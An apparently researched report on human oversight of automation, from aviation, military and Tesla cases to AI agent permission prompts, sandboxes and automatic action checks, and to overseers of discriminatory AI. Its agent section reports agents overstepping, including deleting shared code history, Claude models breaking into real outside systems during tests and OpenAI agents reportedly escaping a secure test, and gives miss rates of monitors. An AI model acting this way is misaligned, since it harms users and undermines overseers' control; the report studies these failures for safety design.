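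Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that he doubted there was much analysis to prove the changes would improve safety. NHTSA's early tests gave some support to that doubt. With the camera that watches the driver obscured, testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. By early May 2024, the agency had also identified 20 crashes in updated cars:

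| Type of crash | Before the recall | In updated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Driver cancelled the automatic steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Car lost its grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The totals are not comparable, because the first column covers more than five years and the second less than five months. The mix of crashes is more informative. The recall mostly addressed attention and confusion over what was switched on, which have little to do with grip on a wet road. If it had halved the first two kinds of crash and left the third unchanged, loss of grip would have accounted for 47% of the crashes, or nine or ten of the 20, but it accounted for only six. This is discouraging, though chance could still explain it. Tesla had also released a separate update to reduce skidding, which may have lowered the number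 of loss-of-grip crashes.

NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison of crash rates. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99% of the recalled cars had received the update by January 2026. That figure does not measure whether the update's new alerts and limits make drivers pay more attention.

In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths in cars with one of Tesla's systems reportedly engaged. FSD (Full Self-Driving) is Tesla's more capable system, which also needs a driver's supervision. That a system was engaged does not prove that it caused the crash, and partial redaction of the federal records limits what the public can learn from them.

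### Limits on where and when the car may drive

A manufacturer can prevent some misuse by making a feature unavailable outside its intended conditions. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, also level 2 systems, offer hands-free driving only on highways that the companies have mapped, and both use a camera to check where the driver is looking. Staying on such roads avoids most cross traffic. In 2023, a Tesla in Virginia hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway, a crash that NHTSA believes an attentive driver could have avoided. Limiting Autopilot to highways without junctions would have kept it off that road.

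Crashes still happen on mapped highways. In early 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, and three people died. Investigators would need to know how many miles people drove with each system, and on what roads, to say whether systems limited to mapped highways are safer.

Waymo's robotaxis operate only in mapped areas and have no human driver to alert. In 2025, the company's researchers reported about 80% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This comparison accounts for miles driven, which crash files lack, but it cannot show how much of the reduction came from the geographic limit rather than the sensors and software. A map also contains little information about temporary hazards. CBT News reported in November 2026 that NHTSA was examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles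 over violations involving school buses. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed a software fix in November 2025.

Weather and light can also take a car outside its intended conditions. FSD relies on cameras and is meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is poor. NHTSA began investigating this warning in October 2024 and moved to a more detailed engineering analysis in March 2026, with nine crashes on file, one of them fatal. Electrek quotes the agency's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the software "did not detect common roadway conditions", including sun glare, fog and dust, that impaired the cameras.

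NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) continues the investigation and asks whether FSD warns drivers early enough to respond. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, says the agency is also asking about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned this alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A driver who is looking away is more likely to miss the newer version.

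### Air France 447: a warning that stopped in a stall

One of Airbus's hard limits prevents stalls, which happen when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Under normal conditions, the computers stop a pilot from raising the nose that far. Kahn and colleagues note that both Airbus and Boeing aircraft are very safe, so a few crashes cannot show whether Airbus's hard limits or Boeing's soft ones are better.

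An Airbus hard limit depends on reliable sensor readings. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched off the hard limit that normally prevents a stall. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

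The 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, explains why the stall warning then behaved so confusingly. The warning depended on small vanes outside the aircraft that measure the angle of the oncoming air. A vane needs enough airflow to give a reliable reading, so when measured airspeed was below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped.

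In the stall, the aircraft was falling with its nose up, and its measured airspeed dropped below 60 knots. This made the angle-of-attack reading invalid, so the stall warning stopped even though the stall was severe. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Pulling the nose back up could silence it, so a pilot who judged each action by the warning would have learned to raise the nose when it needed to be lowered.

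Ignoring the vanes at very low speeds was sensible, since they might otherwise have set off false alarms. But the designers used silence to mean both "no stall" and "no usable reading". Clinicians who see no score from an AI can face the same ambiguity. A separate message that the stall warning was unavailable would at least have distinguished the two. The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator review how stall warnings work when measured speed is very low.

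The cut-out cannot explain why the pilots initially failed to respond, because the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds without any of them mentioning a stall. The possible causes listed by the BEA include a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude. The pilots' guidance display had also at times indicated that they should raise the nose. Kahn and colleagues cite the many other alerts, and the concern that pilots lose skill when automation protects them so well. Investigators could reconstruct the pilots' actions from the flight recorders, but could not determine how much each of these causes contributed to their confusion.

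### The 737 MAX: testing one warning at a time

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. Pilots could counteract it with switches on the control column, but it could activate again five seconds after they released them. To keep it from activating again, they had to cut the power to the motor that moved the horizontal tail. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

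Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement and counteract it. It had tested this in a simulator but, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore had only the movement to deal with. On the real flights, the faulty sensor reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall that was not happening, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to identify the most urgent problem from several warnings with a common cause.

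The NTSB found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would. In 2019 it recommended that manufacturers test the combined effect of all the alerts a failure can cause, and that aircraft help pilots see which problem to deal with first. An alert that works well alone in a trial may work much less well in an emergency that sets off several others.

Another alert should have warned the pilots that the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended it to be standard on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display of the angle itself. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, after deliveries had begun, and planned to correct it in a later update.

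One sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was off by about 21 degrees, easily enough to trigger the alert. Indonesian investigators concluded that without the alert, crews could not report the disagreement and engineers had less help finding the faulty sensor. The alert might have done little good in the air, since it would have been one of several and would not have stopped MCAS. It would probably have been most useful on the ground, where engineers had time to investigate.

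The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely. An extra pilot in the cockpit may have helped them diagnose the problem. Investigators seldom have such a close comparison, but with only one flight of each kind they cannot tell how much the extra pilot mattered.

Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle becomes too high. It also made the disagreement alert work on every aircraft. The original MCAS shows a weakness of soft limits. Pilots could technically override it, but many did not know it existed, and they had to override it while dealing with several misleading warnings.

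### An automatic limit that saves pilots

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System also takes control from the pilot, but its record is much better. It has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014, and the Air Force later added it to the F-35. It is meant to save pilots who have lost consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or concentrated so hard on a target that they have stopped noticing the ground. According to Air Force figures cited by Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths happened in crashes where a working aircraft flew into the ground.

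An unconscious pilot cannot respond to an ordinary ground-proximity alert, so the system flies the escape itself. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map and continually calculates whether the escape would still clear the ground. It takes over only when further delay would make the escape too late, then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

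The late trigger is the main protection against false interventions. Fighter pilots often fly fast and low on purpose, and a system that stepped in early would keep interrupting them. By the last possible moment, an alert pilot will nearly always have pulled up already, so the few who have not are likely to need help. The engineers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. Pilots can also override the system. Waiting leaves a smaller margin for errors in the map or in the aircraft's estimate of its own position.

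MCAS could act repeatedly on one faulty reading, early in a flight and while the pilots were fully conscious. The Air Force system makes one short manoeuvre when a healthy pilot would almost never object. A limit that takes control, whether hard or soft, is safer if its designers can confine it to cases where the person is very probably wrong or unable to act.

By 2019, the Air Force had credited the system with saving eight pilots and seven F-16s, and the total has grown since. In 2016, a trainee lost consciousness in a turn and the aircraft dived from about 17,000 feet while the instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive after it had passed below 9,000 feet. The trainee could not have responded to any warning in time, so the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed without the system, which makes this clearer evidence of a benefit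 than most cases in this field provide.

Still, a list of rescues has the opposite bias to a list of crashes, because it leaves out collisions the system failed to prevent and manoeuvres it interrupted needlessly. A stronger test would compare ground collisions per flying hour before and after 2014, and count unwanted interventions as well as rescues.

### Patriot: when the default is to fire

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on the system for decades, traces the automatic mode to an earlier system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft, where objects are much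 easier to misidentify. The Army's original guidance was not to use automatic mode.

This changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which operators used the automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, Army guidance had made automatic mode the default for combat. The Army also reduced its crews' training and experience, although Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that crews would trust the automation too much. Crews trained on fixed drills and had little practice in questioning the system's output.

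In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Another battery locked its radar on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. These incidents made up a quarter of the system's 12 engagements in the war, according to Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents.

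After the loss of the Tornado, commanders introduced an operating limit that kept launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready. This should have given people time for a second look. Then radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher became available, and the missile hit the F/A-18.

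The limit worked mechanically, but the officer did not know or did not remember what lifting it would do. Lifting it was supposed to allow a decision about firing, but the launcher could then fire without any further decision. A safer design would have required a separate order to fire a ready launcher.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had enough information to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The board knew the track was false and could pick out the evidence for that, while the officer had only moments to interpret the same evidence among everything else. The crews had also done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley wrote his own account after the event too, but his 1992 warning came before it, which makes his explanation harder to dismiss as hindsight.

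Technical faults contributed, along with training and default settings. Ding reports that earlier tests had shown Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radar, the mistake that led to the loss of the Tornado. The Army had neither corrected the problem nor taught operators about it. The system's method of identifying friendly aircraft had also performed poorly in exercises. Even a more sceptical crew would have had little information with which to contradict the system.

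In 2026 ARI, an American AI policy group, proposed a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon fires, with exceptions for urgent defence. It says the Tornado's crew died after an engagement of less than ten seconds. According to a British inquiry that Ding quotes, the operators had about one minute to decide. If the inquiry is right, the proposed minimum would not have saved the Tornado, because the operators already had more than five seconds. A person needs both time and information that could reveal the mistake.

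After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force imposed a much stricter limit and allowed Patriot to fire only with its specific permission. There were no more friendly-fire incidents, but there were also no more Patriot launches. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request permission, so the limit could have left troops undefended. Iraq fired no more of these missiles, so the lack of further incidents is almost no evidence that the limit was a good one.

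In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software had kept it from tracking the missile properly. The error grew the longer the computer ran, and the battery had been on for about 100 hours. A few days earlier, the Army had warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Had it set a limit in hours, crews would have known when to restart the computer.

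### The USS Vincennes: when people overrule a correct machine

The US Navy's Aegis system has automatic modes much like Patriot's, but the Navy has given people a larger role. Several trained sailors normally help identify an aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned that some of the equipment might malfunction. Kahn and colleagues use this contrast to argue that organisations can make automation bias more or less likely even when their technology is similar.

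A disaster also occurred under the Navy's approach on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had been warned to expect an attack. Aegis correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter would. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on their radar.

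Unlike the Patriot crews, who followed a system that was wrong, the crew of the Vincennes acted against correct data from Aegis. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that distrusting automation can also be dangerous, but the crew may have misread Aegis rather than distrusted it. The display made misreading easy because it showed the airliner's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive figures in their heads or on paper.

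Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of the rate of climb or descent. He had used similar systems on ships in the Vietnam War, but he lost the argument. Ding also describes another possible cause, which is that Aegis gave the airliner a new track number. The crew may then have asked about the old number, which now belonged to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. An alert that the number had changed could have prevented this confusion.

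Comparing the two services is not a clean test of training or defaults, because the accidents happened 15 years apart, with different weapons, targets and threats, and nobody counted how many mistakes each approach had prevented. The accidents show that neither trust in the machine nor a larger role for people was enough to prevent an accident when the information on the screen was wrong or hard to read.

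Investigators are also most likely to find causes where they look for them. By Ding's count, the 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

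## Usage records of approval prompts and action limits in AI agents

AI agents record almost every action they take, including the harmless ones, so the companies that make them can count how often people approve those actions. Accident files, by contrast, leave out journeys that ended safely.

### Permission requests as alerts

When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs with manual approval, it can read files freely but must show the user the planned action and wait for approval before changing a file or running most commands. Manual approval was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic began starting most subscribers' new sessions in a mode where a separate AI model reviews actions instead of the user. Users can still choose manual approval. An email agent may also ask the user before sending a message, and a shopping agent before paying. Each request alerts the user that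 the next action could be a mistake. It is also a soft limit, because the agent cannot continue without approval but the user can give it with one click.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some of these mistakes that agents made at the company. One agent misread an instruction and deleted versions of code from a shared repository, and another tried to restructure a live database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

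Most alerts in hospitals and aircraft respond to signs of a problem. But a permission request usually depends only on the type of action, so deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database can produce the same request. In alarm theory terms, the threshold is extremely low, so few dangerous actions go ahead without a request, but nearly all requests are for harmless actions.

### What a 97% approval rate cannot show

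Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article reported 93%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but it could equally mean that the agent rarely does anything wrong. Anthropic also says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and a user who approves 97% may or may not have caught the dangerous one.

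The company points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Users therefore don't accept everything, but this rate is a poor measure of how much less attention they pay to single commands. People can reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas they have little reason to object to a routine command.

By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval request, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. The approval rate therefore covers only the requests that users have not switched off.

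### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer to a permission request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, but didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

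Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Of the commands the check allowed, testers refused 6 and approved 110.

This is far better evidence of over-reliance than the approval rate. Each tester also faced only one dangerous command, which is closer to real work than the experiments in which half of an AI's advice was wrong. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so programmers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it announced the change of default.

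Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like the alert fatigue that hospitals worry about, although testers who reached 50 requests may have clicked through requests faster from the start. Fatigue can explain only part of the low refusal rate, because testers still approved five out of six dangerous commands early in a session.

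### Limits that make requests unnecessary

Sandboxing limits which files and network addresses an agent can use, so the agent can work within those limits without asking for permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The operating system lets the agent change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved addresses. If the agent tries to exceed these limits, the user gets a permission request.

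Anthropic argues that an agent needs limits on both network and file access. An agent misled by a malicious web page could send private files to a stranger if it had no network limit, or interfere with the sandbox if it had no file limit.

The 84% figure measures convenience. Nobody counted how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented, so the case for its safety is based on its design. Like other hard limits, the sandbox does not depend on an attentive user. It does not protect the project's own files, though, so the user still needs a way to undo changes to them.

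Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give illustrative figures from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its programming agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have received 720 requests instead of 3.

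### How often the automatic check is wrong

Anthropic's article on how it built the check gives error rates from two sets of real actions. Among 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. Among 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The 52 include only actions that someone refused at the time or flagged later, so they leave out any mistakes that nobody noticed.

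The check has two stages. The first is fast and leans towards blocking, so it flags 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. The second is slower and rechecks the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If one action in a thousand is overeager, the second stage avoids about 780 false alarms for each extra miss. This is worthwhile if a false alarm delays the agent by a few seconds and a miss takes an hour to repair, but not if the miss destroys a company's records.

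In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. A user who reads the approval prompt has an advantage over the check because they know what they meant.

Both the agent and the check run on Claude models, so they may share some errors. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the check because a persuasive one could lead it to approve a bad action, much as a confident list of diagnoses misled radiologists. Withholding them removes one source of shared error but does not fill gaps in what the models know.

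Results from other tests vary widely. OpenAI's reviewing agent caught 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager actions, though Trębacz and colleagues warn that the agent doesn't guarantee security. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in which Claude Code's check missed 81% of the risky actions, partly because some actions never reached the check. A company can't assume that its own miss rate will match any of these results, because its work will contain a different mix of clear and ambiguous cases.

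Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The lower rate may not be due to the check, because users chose which one to use, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In addition, a model rather than a person graded the harm.

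### When OpenAI and Amazon want agents to ask

OpenAI's rules depend on the product and the action. For ChatGPT's connections to services such as email, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions and allow everything. An action may need additional safety review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo, such as sending an email, deleting a record, changing security settings or buying something. Users cannot choose "Always allow" for actions that need this review, and ChatGPT may refuse some requests instead of asking for approval.

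Codex starts with network access off and normally works only in the current project folder, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's workplace agents need approval by default before they change anything, but OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* notes that the agent's builder can alter this.

The rule for purchases is stricter. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announces a payment system that requires a security check for every purchase an agent makes. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The scan proves that the user was present, but they may approve a purchase without reading the total. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

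*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, summarises the company's response to a US government inquiry of January 2026. It warns that if people have to approve every action, approval "becomes reflexive rather than deliberate" and they take the blame for a task they were bound to fail. AWS would reserve human decisions for high-consequence actions, such as changing valuable live data, moving money or sending sensitive information outside the company. It would have software outside the agent enforce the other limits, because a model can be manipulated into ignoring its instructions.

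AWS wants companies to give agents more freedom one type of task at a time, using records of what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. The record of what happened matters most because, if reviewers approve by reflex, their agreement is weak evidence that the agent was right.

In separate guidance, AWS suggests letting agents read data freely, having one person approve each low-risk change, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and outside messages. If an agent makes hundreds of small changes a day, approving each one could again lead to too many requests, the problem AWS warns about. AWS also allows a reviewer to approve a whole pattern of routine actions once, which avoids this problem but makes that single decision much more important.

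### Two hundred actions a day

Suppose an office agent takes 200 actions a day. About 14 of them, the same share that left the sandbox in OpenAI's figures, are costly or hard to undo, such as paying an invoice or deleting a record. Over 100 days, 100 of its 20,000 actions would do serious harm, and 90 of those are among the 1,400 costly or irreversible ones. The user is as alert as Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests of the day and 5% after that, and never refuses a useful action. The designs then compare as follows:

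| Design | Requests a day | Harmful actions stopped, out of 100 | Useful actions blocked in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | 200 | 8 | 0 |
| Ask only about costly or irreversible actions | 14 | 15 | 0 |
| The same, but the user catches 60% | 14 | 54 | 0 |
| Forbid those actions in advance | 0 | 90 | 1,310 |

Cutting the requests from 200 to 14 a day helps mainly by giving the user time to check each one more carefully. At a minute each, 14 requests take 14 minutes, while 200 take over three hours. The user also has more reason to take each request seriously, because about one in 16 is harmful instead of one in 200. In the chemical-plant experiments, students checked most alarms even when only one in ten was true, if checking was easy and they had time. A catch rate of 60% is therefore a plausible assumption, though not a measured result.

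Forbidding the actions prevents the most harm, even if the user is inattentive, but it also blocks 13 useful actions a day, which the user must then do by hand or find a way around. A company could set narrower limits, such as letting the agent pay regular suppliers up to $200 without asking, forbidding it to delete customer records, and requiring approval for any other payment. If limits like these automatically allowed or blocked 10 of the 14 actions, the user would have only four requests a day to review.

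If the error rates that Anthropic measured for programming also held for office work, an automatic check on the 1,400 costly or irreversible actions would stop about 75 of the 90 harmful ones and wrongly block about five useful ones, which looks better than any row of the table. At the 81% miss rate that Machine Heart reported, it would stop only about 17 harmful actions.

Ten of the harmful actions are routine, such as entering a wrong figure in a spreadsheet. Designs that don't ask for approval of routine actions stop none of them, and asking before every action stops very few. Backups and later review would limit this harm more than another approval prompt.

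### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, someone using an agent must finish their own task while also judging steps that arrive faster than anyone can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do exactly what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

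As the agent takes over work that used to keep the user's skills in practice, the user becomes less able to recognise a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it fails. They add that a feedback loop is possible if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, because agents may come to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve.

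Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits the claim about fatigue, at least within one session. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about loss of skill over months or years mostly on users' own accounts and research into other uses of AI and automation. They present the feedback loop as a risk, not as something observed in a deployed agent.

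Mitchell and colleagues largely accept that fewer, better-chosen requests would preserve people's attention. Their remedies include written limits on what an agent may do alone, review of a finished batch of work instead of each step, and explicit verification before a consequential action. The rate at which users reject Claude Code's plans also suggests that people engage more with a request when they can see its purpose.

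But fewer requests do not keep people's skills up, and may reduce their practice, as could happen to radiologists who read only the films an AI passes to them. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. They doubt that better software alone would be enough, because explanations still help only if users are able and willing to question them.

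Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. A company could do this with its own staff, as Anthropic did with paid testers, to learn how often they miss errors, which the approval rate doesn't show. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge employees' performance.

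### Limits that exist only in the instructions

A rule about when an agent must ask for approval is useful only if it is enforced. OpenAI's earlier web-browsing agent, Operator, was supposed to get confirmation before any purchase or other significant action. After a journalist told OpenAI about an incident, the company acknowledged that Operator occasionally failed to ask, the NZ Herald reported. An approval step is more dependable if the payment system blocks unapproved purchases than if the step relies on the agent to ask.

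Anthropic made a similar case for enforced limits in mid-2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). The company argued that safety depends on fixed limits on an agent's files, network and working environment, and that permission requests and the model's own safeguards are not enough by themselves.

Claude models working without such a limit then broke into real outside systems in four incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

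Only the instructions separated the test from the real world. A working network limit would have kept the models away from outside systems, whatever they believed about their surroundings. Engineers can check the limit before such a test by trying to reach a harmless outside address from inside the test environment, and they should repeat the check whenever the configuration changes.

Even a limit that engineers enforce can fail. FBC News' *OpenAI unveils Astra AI model with improved speed, new concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AWS recommends keeping activity logs where agents cannot edit them, so that a company can check whether its limits worked.

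## Experiments on whether human overseers correct discriminatory decisions

The European Union relies partly on human overseers to keep AI from discriminating. Its AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including many in hiring and lending. The current text of the oversight rule, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

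The article does not specify how to tell whether an overseer is aware enough or require evidence that overseers' decisions are fair. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether oversight is effective.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and the amended *Article 113* sets the new dates. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

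### Hiring and lending with a fair and a discriminatory AI

The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the most direct test of whether overseers prevent discrimination. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between applicants (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

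The applicants were 528 members of the public. They had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they borrowed experimental money, tripled it and decided how much to pay back. Hiring professionals earned more if they picked someone who was good at sums, and bankers earned more if they picked someone who repaid generously.

Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with applicants described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. About a third had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

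The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, for example with two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female". Few overseers in real workplaces are likely to get such a clear warning.

The professionals were nevertheless as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias.

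The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But a weak influence can still cause discrimination if it always favours the same group. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. If so, making them more aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, would have addressed the wrong problem.

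Measuring accuracy would also have failed to reveal the discrimination. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, so by the usual standard they relied on AI too little. An alert that persuaded them to follow the generic AI more often could have increased both their earnings and their discrimination against women.

The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one. For example, people who preferred applicants of their own nationality could override the fair AI to choose them. In interviews, 13 of the participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. An alert about possible discrimination may therefore do little unless the employer makes clear that it wants people to act on it.

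The experiment cannot show whether the warning helped, because everyone with the generic AI received it. They might have discriminated more without the warning. The fair AI predicted bankers' outcomes less accurately than the generic AI (84.5% compared with 91.7%), although both figures may be too high because the researchers did not use a separate test set. An AI that ignores gender can still treat men and women differently if it uses something related to gender, such as income.

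### A harsh mark with an AI label

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the full results of the experiment in which teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they thought an AI had given it. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of its five answers were right. The work deserved either 8 or 2, depending on the version. The researchers randomly told teachers that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI.

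The main measure, the "grading fairness gap", was the distance between a teacher's final mark and the correct one, not inequality between students. When the 5 was too harsh, the average gap was 1.4 points with the colleague's label and 1.6 with the AI label. After adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap with the colleague's label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference.

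The experiment suggests one way discrimination could go uncorrected by an overseer, although it did not compare groups of students and so does not measure discrimination. If an AI marked one group's work too harshly, teachers might leave more of the error in place than if a colleague had made it. A third of a point is small on one exercise, but it could matter to a student near the pass mark. Teachers in the experiment could work out the correct mark from the list, which is rarely possible with an essay.

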